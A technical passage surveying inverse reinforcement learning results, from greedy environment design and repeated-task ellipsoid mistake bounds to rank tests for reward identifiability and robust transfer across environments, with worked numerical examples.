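
The hardest assumption to satisfy is control over the transition rules. In the tournament, the expert must be able to jump between any two states in a single step. An experimenter who puts a mouse in a maze can move the walls, but no arrangement of walls will let the mouse get from one corner to the opposite one in a single step. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest more modest changes such as moving objects or adding obstacles. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention the mass and friction of objects a robot handles, and road conditions in a driving simulator.

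Amin and Singh also consider unlimited control unrealistic, so they turn to a learner that must choose from a given set of environments. Trying all of them would give the learner all the information it can get, though that may not be enough to identify the reward. The learner's task is to get most of that information from a few environments.

They measure progress by the volume of reward functions not yet ruled out. A reward function is a point in a d-dimensional box, with one axis for each state. Every observed policy adds Ng and Russell's inequalities for that environment, which cut off part of the box. Let K be the part that remains. One can also weight the volume by a prior over rewards, or count the remaining candidates if the list is finite.

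The learner does not know in advance which policy it will see, so the greedy rule prepares for the least informative one:

1. For each available environment, consider every policy that is optimal under some reward in K.
2. Compute the volume each policy would cut off, and note the smallest.
3. Choose the environment for which this smallest cut is largest.

Suppose the learner can choose between corridors of six, nine and ten steps, with x worth 1 and y anywhere between 0 and 1. The ten-step corridor divides the range of y at 0.430, 0.531, 0.656 and 0.81. The largest piece runs from 0 to 0.430, so the learner will rule out at least 0.570 of the range. It would rule out at least 0.522 with the nine-step corridor and 0.344 with the six-step corridor, so it picks ten steps. If y is worth 0.5, the range from 0.430 to 0.531 remains. The six-step corridor has no threshold in that range, but the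 nine-step corridor has one at 0.478, so the learner picks nine steps next and narrows the range to 0.478 to 0.531.

### Why the greedy rule is nearly optimal

Greedy choices can be poor when two experiments are valuable together but not separately. The volume measure rules this out because it has diminishing returns (submodularity). Each experiment removes the rewards that contradict its result, and earlier experiments may have already removed some of them. In the corridor example, the nine-step corridor would have cut off 0.888 of the range if the learner had used it first, but it cuts off only 0.048 after the ten-step corridor.

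The proof compares the greedy rule with the best strategy for n environments, the one that guarantees the largest total cut. Amin and Singh call this cut OPT_n. Suppose the greedy learner has so far cut off a volume f that is smaller than OPT_n. If it now ran the best strategy as well, those n environments together would have to close the gap OPT_n − f. Because of diminishing returns, the n individual cuts, each measured from the learner's present position, add up to at least that gap, so at least one environment must close at least 1/n of it.

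The size of a cut depends on how informative the expert's policy is, so the proof assumes the least informative possible policy in every environment. The best strategy must still reach OPT_n against these policies, unless no reward fits them all, in which case the whole volume is removed. So even in the worst case, some environment closes 1/n of the gap, and the greedy rule finds one that is at least as good.

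Each greedy choice therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/n. After B choices, the gap is at most OPT_n × exp(−B/n). If V is the volume of the whole box, it falls below ε after at most

B = n ln(V/ε)

environments. For example, if ε is 1% of the box, the greedy learner needs at most 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy, so 23 are enough to come within 1% of what the best strategy can guarantee with five.

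This guarantee is useful for a short list of candidates. To fall short of the best strategy by no more than one candidate out of 1,000, the greedy learner needs up to ln(1,000) = 6.9 times as many environments. The guarantee is much weaker for continuous rewards in many dimensions, because volume is a poor measure of accuracy there. In a box with 100 dimensions, shortening every side by 4.5% removes 99% of the volume, so a learner could come within 1% of the best strategy's volume and still know almost nothing about any single reward. If the best strategy narrows every reward to a tenth of its range, it leaves 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the box. To guarantee a volume of that order, the greedy learner needs up to ln(10¹⁰⁰) = 230 times as many environments.

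By contrast, one gamble environment halves the interval of every state except the best and the worst, so with 100 states it reduces the volume by a factor of 2⁹⁸.

### The maze experiment

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule in 2016 on a 10 × 10 grid in which the learner could place walls between cells. One random cell had a reward of 10, five others had 1, and the rest had none. The simulated expert acted optimally with a discount factor of 0.8. They measured the error of an inferred reward in the cell where it was largest, and averaged this over 20 simulations.

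An estimate that gets the large reward exactly right and misses all five small ones has an error of 1. To do better, the learner must find out where the small rewards are and roughly how large they are. This requires unusual mazes, because at a discount of 0.8 the expert chooses a small reward over the large one only if the large one is at least eleven steps further away, and two cells of an open 10 × 10 grid are at most 18 steps apart.

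A single maze was far from enough to identify the reward. Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes and, for each, ten settings of Ng and Russell's heuristic for picking one reward from the feasible set. The best combination of maze and setting still had an error above 5.

They then compared three ways of choosing a new maze in each round. The first placed each possible wall with a probability of 50%. The second drew a separate wall density for each row and column, which produced more varied mazes with some nearly open rows and some nearly solid ones. In the third, the greedy learner drew ten of these varied mazes and picked the best, using volumes estimated from 1,000 sampled rewards.

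After 25 rounds with full policies, the greedy learner had an error of 0.27, while the better of the two random methods had an error of 0.97. On average, that random method did about as well as an estimate that misses every small reward. The greedy learner had reached that level after 16 rounds and was still improving, whereas the random methods seemed to have stalled. Amin and Singh suggest that typical random mazes could provide no more information. Choosing among only ten mazes per round made this much difference even though the theorem assumes that the learner searches the whole set.

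The greedy rule only chooses the mazes, so the learner still has to pick one reward from the volume that remains. All three methods picked it with the same extension of Ng and Russell's heuristic. For each state, the extension takes the smallest margin by which the expert's action beats an alternative in any of the mazes, then maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. A penalty weight of about 1 or more produced a reward of zero everywhere, so Amin and Singh used 0.5. Much smaller weights gave similar results.

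Amin and Singh also ran the comparison with demonstrations in place of full policies. They filled in arbitrary actions for the cells a demonstration did not visit, then computed the volume as if the expert had chosen those actions. This keeps the calculation simple, but a wrong guess in one unvisited cell can exclude the true reward. They show these results only in a graph. The error of 0.27 applies to a learner that sees what the expert would do in all 100 cells of every maze.

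A more recent test gives better evidence that the choice of maze matters when the learner sees only demonstrations. Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 random 49-state mazes and one demonstration from an entropy-regularised expert per round. When their rule chose the mazes, 20 demonstrations were enough to match the result of 100 demonstrations from mazes taken in turn.

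## Learning a reward over a sequence of tasks

A person's goals change from task to task, but some of what they care about stays the same. For example, a driver has different aims when commuting, shopping and parking, but keeps the same driving manners. Amin and colleagues developed repeated inverse reinforcement learning, which models these two parts separately. The person has a lasting reward θ, one number per state, which the learner does not know. Each task t adds its own reward R_t, which the learner knows, and the person maximises the sum θ + R_t. The tasks share states, actions and a discount factor, but may differ in starting states and transition rules.

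In the paper's driving example, R_t rewards an autonomous car for completing a parallel park. A designer can easily write this reward down, but a car that maximised it alone might block in neighbouring cars. θ captures the principles of good driving that rule this out, which also apply to every other trip. The learner tries to use few demonstrations, each of which gives the discounted share of time that the person's policy spends in each state.

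### Pricing every state at once

Suppose first that the learner chooses the tasks. Amin and Singh used gambles to locate hidden rewards, which required changing the transition rules. Here the learner can keep one environment and change only the task rewards R_t. It picks a reference state that the person cannot leave, where both θ and R_t are zero. In every other state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state. The person therefore stays in state s if θ(s) + R_t(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative.

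The learner can then halve each state's range with each demonstration, as it did with the gambles. Suppose the hidden reward is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. Task rewards of 0, −0.5 and −0.25 make the person stay, leave and stay, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.5. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, and after seven the midpoint of the range is within 0.01 of the hidden reward.

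The person starts in a random state, so the shares of time show the choices in all states together. The learner needs no tournament, so seven demonstrations are enough for four states or a million. However, a single recorded run would still show the choice in only one state.

### Why a known task reward fixes the scale

Amin and Singh showed that without task rewards, no experiment can distinguish θ from 2θ. A known task reward separates them because its scale is fixed. For example, a task reward of −0.5 makes the person leave if θ(s) is 0.3 but stay if θ(s) is 0.6.

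Adding a constant to θ in every state still does not change which policies are optimal, and Amin and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity left. If two rewards θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant and the task reward is −θ′, a person with reward θ′ is indifferent between all policies, while a person with reward θ still prefers some states to others. The zero reward is also no longer a special case, because someone with no lasting preferences maximises R_t.

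All this assumes that the person weighs the task reward as the learner thinks. A driver who cares twice as much about parking as the learner thinks maximises θ + 2R_t, which produces the same behaviour as θ/2 + R_t, so the learner infers half the true reward. The error is harmless while the driver keeps that weighting, but it leads to wrong predictions if the driver cares less about the next task.

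### Tasks in any order

In the paper's other setting, the learner cannot choose its tasks, just as a car cannot choose its trips. The tasks can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary to make the learner fail. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's value is more than ε below that of the best policy, the learner has made a mistake and the person gives a demonstration. Otherwise the person does nothing. Amin and colleagues measure value as discounted reward per step, so ε = 0.1 allows an average loss of up to 0.1 per step.

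The learner keeps an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval, which contains θ. It has d dimensions, one for each state except the reference state. The learner proposes the policy that would be best if θ were at the ellipsoid's centre, c. Let x be the list of time shares under the proposal and x* the list under the person's policy. The value of the proposal is (θ + R_t)·x, which means that each state's reward is multiplied by its share of time and the results are added up. After a mistake, two inequalities hold:

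(θ + R_t)·(x* − x) > ε, because the proposal was poor, and

(c + R_t)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the proposal was the best one for c.

Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward:

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

A flat cut through the centre divides the ellipsoid in half, and θ is known to lie in one of the halves. The learner discards the other half and encloses the remaining one in the smallest possible ellipsoid, whose centre determines the next proposal.

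With two unknown rewards, the ellipsoid starts as a disc, and the first cut leaves half of it. The smallest ellipse around that half is two thirds as wide as the disc perpendicular to the cut and 15% wider than the disc parallel to it, with its centre a third of the way from the old centre to the rim. Its area is 77% of the disc's, so replacing the half-disc with the ellipse undoes more than half of the cut's reduction in area. In return, the learner has to store only a centre and a shape, however many cuts it has made. The reduction gets smaller as dimensions are added, with the new ellipsoid keeping 84% of the volume in three dimensions and 95% in ten.

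### Counting the mistakes

The volume lemma, a standard result from linear programming, states that each such step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). The initial volume and a positive lower bound on the volume are therefore enough to bound the number of mistakes.

At the start, θ lies in a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. The smallest ball containing this cube has radius √d.

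The final volume has a lower bound because every cut keeps the rewards close to θ. If a cut discards a reward θ′, then (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) < 0. Combined with the previous inequality, this gives (θ − θ′)·(x* − x) > ε. The time shares in x* and x each add up to at most 1, so the absolute differences between them add up to at most 2. Hence θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one state. Every reward in the original cube that is within ε/2 of θ in all states therefore survives every cut. Even if θ is in a corner of the original cube, these rewards contain a ball of radius ε/4.

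The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. After M mistakes,

M/(2(d + 1)) ≤ d log √d − d log(ε/4), so M ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

This bound is of order d² log(d/ε). For four states, d is 3, and with ε = 0.1 the learner makes at most 101 mistakes. The expression d² log(d/ε) alone gives 31, so the omitted constant factor is more than 3. The bound of 101 is loose partly because the lemma guarantees only a 12% reduction in volume per cut, while the true figure in three dimensions is 16%. Using the true figure lowers the bound to 74.

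The bound does not depend on the number of tasks or policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance to other cars, d is the number of features, and the bound does not depend on the number of states either.

Amin and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε) mistakes. In each task, their adversary makes the learner choose between staying in a single state and leaving it. The adversary sets the task reward so that both options are equally likely to be right given all earlier answers, so any learner errs about half the time. One pass over the d states halves the range of possible rewards for each state, and about log(1/ε) passes are possible before the remaining errors are too small to count as mistakes. A learner that chooses its own tasks avoids the factor d because it can ask about all states in one task.

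The upper bound is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of about d. This gap seems to come from the use of ellipsoids, because cutting through the centre of gravity of the remaining region would close it. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of cut for a related problem. By Grünbaum's theorem, a flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at most 63% of the volume on either side, in any number of dimensions. If the learner stored the exact remaining region and based its proposals on the centre of gravity, the derivation above would give a bound of about 2.2 d log(4/ε). This matches the order of the lower bound and comes to 24 mistakes in the four-state example. However, finding a centre of gravity in many dimensions takes far more computation than updating an ellipsoid.

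### Few mistakes without the right reward

A learner can stop making mistakes long before it knows θ. For example, a self-driving car that parks only on empty streets never has to choose between a convenient spot and leaving room for others. It may complete a thousand trips without a correction and still have no useful estimate of the harm in boxing someone in. It may then make its next mistake on the first crowded street. In the extreme case, the same task repeats forever with no task reward. One demonstration is enough for the learner to behave perfectly, but θ remains as ambiguous as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

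Amin and colleagues prove that the reverse does hold. Once no possible task could lead the learner into a mistake, every hidden reward is within ε of the learner's estimate. The proof uses the task reward −c, under which the learner rates all policies equally. If its estimate for some state is off by more than ε, there is a task with this reward in which it can choose wrongly. A learner that takes tasks as they come cannot arrange to face such a task.

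It can use the same trick if the environment is fixed but the task rewards are up to the learner. After order d² log(d/ε) tasks, its estimate is within

ε √((K − 1)/2) / σ

of θ in every state. K is the number of policies, and σ measures how much the time shares vary between policies in the direction where they vary least. If no policy ever reaches some state, σ is zero, and no task reward can reveal what that state is worth. In the stay-or-leave environment with three states besides the reference, K is 8 and σ is 0.47, so the error is at most about 4ε. K can grow exponentially with the number of states, although one may calculate the bound from a small, varied selection of policies.

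The theorem shows only that some way of breaking ties between policies leads to the stated accuracy. Since the learner rates all policies equally, it may happen to propose a good one, and the person then has nothing to correct.

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between behaviour and reward in simulated robot arms. The reward for a task such as closing a drawer was known, but a second reward, for moving at a certain speed, had to be inferred. After learning from a single task, the agent moved at the right speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the inferred reward did not, even in the same task. When the reward was inferred from one type of task, new agents reached only 20–50% of the target speed on other types. Learning from a variety of tasks at once solved the problem.

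### What the person has to judge

The ellipsoid method needs someone who can tell whether a proposed policy loses more than ε. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the answer is only yes or no, and because a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. The second reason suits matters of taste but is weaker when the harm falls on somebody else, such as a neighbour who discovers an hour later that the car is boxed in.

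If the person is too strict and corrects a proposal that loses less than ε, the cut still keeps θ but may remove part of the small cube around it, and the bound on mistakes no longer applies. The demonstration does not have to be perfect, because the derivation requires only that it beat the proposal by more than ε.

In practice the person would watch one run of the policy, which may go well or badly by chance. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person judge single actions and object when an action's Q-value is more than ε below the best. The person then demonstrates from the state where the error occurred, because a run from the usual start might never reach it. One run gives only a noisy estimate of the time shares, so the learner averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut. This raises the bound to order (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)), where δ is the probability that the learner fails.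 For four states, with ε and δ both 0.1, the inequality used in the proof requires about 240,000 mistakes per cut, but the batch size printed in the theorem comes to 26, which is far too small to satisfy it.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019), Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues tested the ellipsoid method in a driving simulator where priorities varied with a known context. For example, an ambulance may leave the road to save time, but a bus should not. They compared the method with descent methods, which improve the estimate in many small steps. The ellipsoid method had the better theoretical bound but needed more demonstrations, partly because it used each one only once, while the descent methods could reuse them. The researchers left the ellipsoid method out of their later tests on sepsis treatment because it requires an expert to monitor the learner constantly.

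### Learning without a judge

The person doesn't have to judge anything if they do every task themselves after the learner proposes a solution. Gollapudi and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that recommends a route and then observes which one the user takes, but receives no rating of its recommendation. Researchers call this problem online inverse linear optimization and measure the total loss over all tasks, so that small losses count too.

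*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a learner that keeps this total below 13√d for any number of tasks, and no learner can improve on the order √d. The learner updates its estimate after every wrong proposal, taking shorter steps in directions it has already explored. It stops shortening those steps once the estimate has moved far from where the shortening began.

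The result assumes that the vector θ has length at most 1. In Amin and colleagues' cube, the length can reach √d, so the bound becomes 13d, or 39 in the four-state example. This allows up to 390 proposals that each lose 0.1, compared with 101 mistakes for the ellipsoid method. But the bound also limits the sum of all smaller losses, which can grow indefinitely under the ellipsoid method. Achieving this bound requires a demonstration for every task.

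A bounded total loss does not guarantee that the learner ever stops making imperfect proposals, because the losses could keep shrinking without reaching zero. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026), which reached the order √d a month earlier by a much slower method, does not claim that the number of imperfect proposals is finite. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that it is finite if some candidate reward separates the person's choice from every alternative by a fixed margin. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Joshi and colleagues for a finite list of candidate rewards that rate each action as simply good or bad. They showed that the number of mistakes need not exceed the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, which means at most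 nine mistakes for 1,000 candidates.

Gupta and colleagues require only that the person's choice be at least as good as the learner's proposal. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) also covers worse choices. If the person's choices fall short of the best by D in total, the learner's loss relative to those choices is at most of order √d + d^(1/4)√D. If the person loses a little on every task, D grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The bound then grows only with the square root of that number, so the learner's average loss relative to the person still falls towards zero.

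## When two environments are enough to identify a reward

Amin and Singh's learner needs many environments because it observes a perfect expert, whose choices show only which action is better. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the expert is entropy-regularised.

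### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose an expert moves between two rooms, A and B, using two buttons. "Stay" keeps the expert where it is and "switch" takes it to the other room. Every step that begins in B earns 1 and every step that begins in A earns 0, whichever button the expert presses. With a discount of 0.9 and an entropy weight λ of 1, the expert presses switch 71.1% of the time when in A and stay 71.1% of the time when in B.

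A second reward produces exactly the same behaviour. It gives 0.9 for pressing switch in A or stay in B, and nothing for the other two choices. The first expert is rewarded for being in B, while the second is rewarded for pressing the buttons that lead there.

Both rewards fit Cao and colleagues' formula for this kind of expert,

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

but with different values v. Under the first reward, v is 1 higher in B than in A. Under the second, it is the same in both rooms. The policy consists of only two independent probabilities, one per room, while the reward has four numbers, so two remain free.

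Now suppose the switch button works only half the time. The expert who likes B presses the buttons that lead there 69.4% of the time, because switching has become less effective. The expert who likes the buttons still presses them 71.1% of the time.

### Subtracting the two equations

The formula holds in each environment with its own policy, value function, transition rules and discount. The reward is the same in both, so it drops out if we subtract one equation from the other:

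λ log π₁(a|s) − λ log π₂(a|s) = [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′)] − [v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′)].

The learner knows the left side from behaviour. The unknowns on the right are the 2|S| values, and each state-action pair gives one linear equation.

In the two-room example, let D₁ be the amount by which B's value exceeds A's when the switch button is reliable, and D₂ the amount when it is not. Comparing the equations for "stay" in the two rooms gives 0.1D₂ − 0.1D₁ = 0.082. Comparing the two buttons in room A gives 0.9D₁ − 0.45D₂ = 0.082. The solution is D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1.82. Substituting D₁ = 1 into the formula gives a reward that is 1 higher in B than in A whichever button the expert presses, which is the true reward.

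This works only if the equations have no solution other than a constant shift. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of potential shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same altered reward. The learner must also know λ, or it can recover the reward only up to scale.

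### The rank test

Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects a demonstration. They put the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ side by side in a matrix with one row per state and action. For the two rooms, with the reliable switch button on the left and the unreliable one on the right, the matrix is:

| Room and button | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
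|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, switch | 1 | −0.9 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| B, switch | −0.9 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where rank is the number of independent rows. The matrix cannot have full rank because a constant shift always remains. Here the first two rows have the same sum as the last two, so at most three rows are independent. The third row is not a combination of the first two, because each of those has identical left and right halves and the third does not. The rank is therefore 3, as required for two states.

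For a case that fails, consider a person who decides every day whether to carry an umbrella. Tomorrow's chance of rain is 75% in one city and 25% in another, whatever today's weather and whatever she carries. With a discount of 0.9, the rows are:

| Weather and action | v₁(rain) | v₁(sun) | v₂(rain) | v₂(sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| Sun, umbrella | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |
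| Rain, no umbrella | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| Sun, no umbrella | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |

The last two rows repeat the first two, so the rank is 2 and the test fails. Although the cities have very different weather, her choices show only what the umbrella is worth to her in rain and in sun, not whether she likes sunny days.

### Other ways to remove the ambiguity

Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. Rolland and colleagues' test then simplifies to subtracting every other action's transition matrix from the first action's, stacking the results, and checking that the rank is |S| − 1. The two-room example passes. At a discount of 0.5, the expert who likes B presses the buttons that lead there only 62.2% of the time, while the one who likes the buttons still presses them 71.1% of the time. The umbrella case fails again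 because both actions have the same transition matrix.

An experimenter can't usually change how patient someone is, but ending the task at random after some steps has the same effect as lowering the discount factor, if the expert takes this into account. In a 2021 test with ten random states and five actions, Cao and colleagues could not recover the reward from an expert with a discount factor of 0.95. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered it up to a constant and a small numerical error.

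A deadline can also resolve the ambiguity within a single environment. On the last step, future rewards no longer matter, so the expert who likes B presses each button half the time, while the one who likes the buttons continues as before. Cao and colleagues prove that an expert's behaviour under a deadline can identify a reward that does not change over time, if the learner knows the reward at the end. In a deterministic environment where the expert can wait in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough.

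The learner can also restrict the rewards it considers. If it assumes that the reward depends only on the room, the reliable switch button alone rules out the second explanation. More generally, Rolland and colleagues let the reward be a weighted sum of d known features and add one column per feature to the matrix. The required rank is then 2|S| + d − 1 if some combination of features gives a constant reward. Otherwise, it is 2|S| + d, and the learner also recovers the constant.

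All these tests use exact transition rules, and rank is extremely sensitive to error. If the learner estimates tomorrow's weather from a finite sample, the figures for days with and without an umbrella will differ slightly by chance, and the umbrella case may appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore compute the second-smallest singular value σ of the estimated matrix, which measures how far it is from failing. The true matrix passes if

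σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. In the two rooms σ is 0.042, so ε must be below 0.023. This means the learner must know how often the switch button works to within about 1.2 percentage points.

### Variables the expert cannot influence

The umbrella case is an instance of a general negative result. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather or a stock market index, has a next value that depends only on its current one. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can then identify an unrestricted reward, even if this variable behaves differently in every environment.

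One can add any bonus to all rewards on rainy days without changing the expert's behaviour. Nothing the expert does affects the rain, so every policy collects the bonus equally often. In each environment, a potential that depends only on the weather produces this bonus. A new climate requires a different potential, but the altered reward is the same, so observing the expert there cannot rule it out. If the weather variable has k possible values, k − 1 numbers remain free besides the overall constant.

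Rolland and colleagues confirmed the positive and negative results numerically in 2022, giving the learner the experts' exact policies. In 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as identification requires. They also recovered the reward up to a constant in a 100-cell grid, using two experts whose steps went astray with different probabilities or who had different discount factors.

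A further experiment added wind, which pushes the agent one extra cell in a random direction. The current wind direction is part of the state, so there are 400 states. Adding experts with different wind patterns reduced the ambiguity at first, but it stopped shrinking after the fourth expert and never disappeared.

A model of a firm deciding how much to invest had the same problem, because the firm's productivity changes at random. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the rank rose to 803, exactly what 400 states and three features require. The negative result therefore applies only if the reward may take any form.

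### Transfer to a third environment

If the agent will never control the weather, it does not need to know whether the expert likes rain. Rolland and colleagues make this precise for an agent that learns from two environments and works in a third. Every reward consistent with the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third if and only if

rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − |S|.

M₁₂ is the matrix from the rank test. M₁₂₃ extends it with |S| columns for the third environment's values, and with rows that equate the reward there with the reward in the first. Under this condition, watching an expert in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward.

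The windy grid meets this condition with four experts. An agent trained on the inferred reward then behaves optimally under any other wind pattern, even though the reward is wrong. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take. The firm's investment policy also transfers from productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 to shocks of size 0.6. In the umbrella example, observing the person in one city is enough to predict what she will carry in any other. But it isn't enough to predict whether she would move to a sunnier city, because moving would give her some control over the weather.

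Observing an expert under two discount factors in one environment is not always enough to predict its behaviour under a third. Rolland and colleagues give a counterexample with three states and two actions. They also prove that two discount factors are enough if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. An action that always leaves the state unchanged has this property.

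### How different the environments are

The rank test classifies environments only as different enough or not, and it assumes that the learner knows the experts' exact policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the test can fail when policies are estimated from a limited number of demonstrations.

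Their example has the same probabilities as the two cities, except that in the second city, carrying an umbrella on a rainy day raises the chance of rain the next day by a small amount β. Any β above zero passes the rank test. Suppose the person gets a reward of 1 on every sunny day, and the learner infers the exact opposite. In the first city, both rewards predict the same behaviour. In the second, with β = 0.01, a person who likes sun carries an umbrella on 49.8% of rainy days and one who likes rain on 50.2%. It would take about 130,000 rainy days to tell them apart with 95% confidence.

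The mistake becomes costly in a third environment, where rain continues for as long as the person carries an umbrella, and one rainy day without it brings permanent sunshine. An agent with the inferred reward tries to keep the rain going and loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, entropy bonus included. (The transition rule printed in the paper is slightly different and would give a loss of about 1.1, but 4.81 is correct for the rule described here.)

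Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring the angle between the sets of reward changes that behaviour in each environment cannot reveal. With two states and two actions, a reward is a point in four dimensions, and each of these sets is a plane. The two planes always share the line of constant shifts, as two pages of a book share its spine. The angle between the planes is the second principal angle, θ₂, which is zero when the rank test fails.

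In the cities with β = 0.01, θ₂ is 0.37 degrees. In the two rooms, θ₂ is 2.7 degrees when the switch button works half the time, and telling the two explanations apart takes nearly 8,000 button presses. A better second environment swaps the two buttons, so that "stay" moves the expert and "switch" does not, and θ₂ is then 84 degrees. In room A, the expert who likes B now presses switch 28.9% of the time and the one who likes the buttons presses it 71.1%, so about a dozen presses are enough to tell them apart.

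The main theorem turns this angle into a bound. Suppose both experts' policies are within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward. In any new environment, an agent trained on that reward then loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the entropy bonus, the size of the rewards and the discount. Halving a small angle quadruples the bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, which is an understatement for the rooms with swapped buttons. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, their formula allows a loss of about 3 × 10¹⁸ times ε̂.

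The theorem is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting the loss. In the 2024 tests, two experts moved through a grid, each with wind from a different direction. When the wind was stronger, the angle was larger and the inferred reward transferred better, both to a new wind direction and to a grid with rearranged controls. Villin and colleagues later used the same ambiguous directions to decide which environments to show the expert.

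A second theorem shows that a reward learned from one expert transfers well if the largest angle between the old and new environments is small. This angle is zero between the two original cities when β = 0.

### Fixing part of the reward in advance

If a second environment is unavailable, an assumption about the reward can replace it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner can identify the reward exactly if it knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. In a model of shopping, for example, one might assume that buying nothing gives zero reward.

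*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a more general assumption of this kind, which it calls an anchor. The learner chooses a policy and fixes its average one-step reward in every state. The data cannot show whether the anchor is right. Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that pressing stay is worth zero in both rooms. From the expert's behaviour with a reliable switch button, it infers a reward of 9 for leaving A and a penalty of 9 for leaving B, which fits that behaviour perfectly. But when the switch button works only half the time, an agent with this reward presses it in room A 84% of the time, compared with the expert's 69%.

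With the anchor in place, the paper compares two ways of transferring the reward from finite data. The modular method estimates the reward in the source environment and treats that estimate as correct when planning in the target, so any remaining error in the source equations passes directly into the target values. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the effect of small errors of this kind but not the effect of sampling errors in the dynamics.

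The paper proves high-probability bounds on the error in the target Q-values for finite classes of candidate functions, and uses them to bound regret. The constants depend on how well the data cover the states and actions that matter. For the coupled method, the source data must also cover whatever the best target policy does. If that policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the source data, the relevant ratio is at least 20. The bound on how much source errors contribute also contains the factor 1/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)), which is 100 when both discounts are 0.9. Results from a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theoretical comparison.

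### Preparing for the worst remaining reward

Instead of removing the ambiguity, a learner can choose something that works tolerably well under every reward that remains. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and acting as if it were true. They would choose

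x* = argmin_x max_r L(r, x),

where r ranges over the feasible rewards and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. When the task is to plan in a new environment, x is a policy and L is its regret.

For example, a learner who assumes that y is not negative and watches a perfect expert in the six-step corridor knows that y is worth between 0 and 0.656, with x worth 1. In cell 1 of the ten-step corridor, going to x is worth 0.430. An agent that goes to x loses up to 0.226, and one that steps onto y loses up to 0.430. If the agent steps onto y 34% of the time, its expected loss is at most 0.148, which is the lowest worst case possible.

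Lazzati and Metelli call this lowest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. They illustrate it with a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate, from six pieces of feedback, how much more she values one driving policy than another. Under the feasible rewards, this difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The best estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 1.64. The true difference is 0.39.

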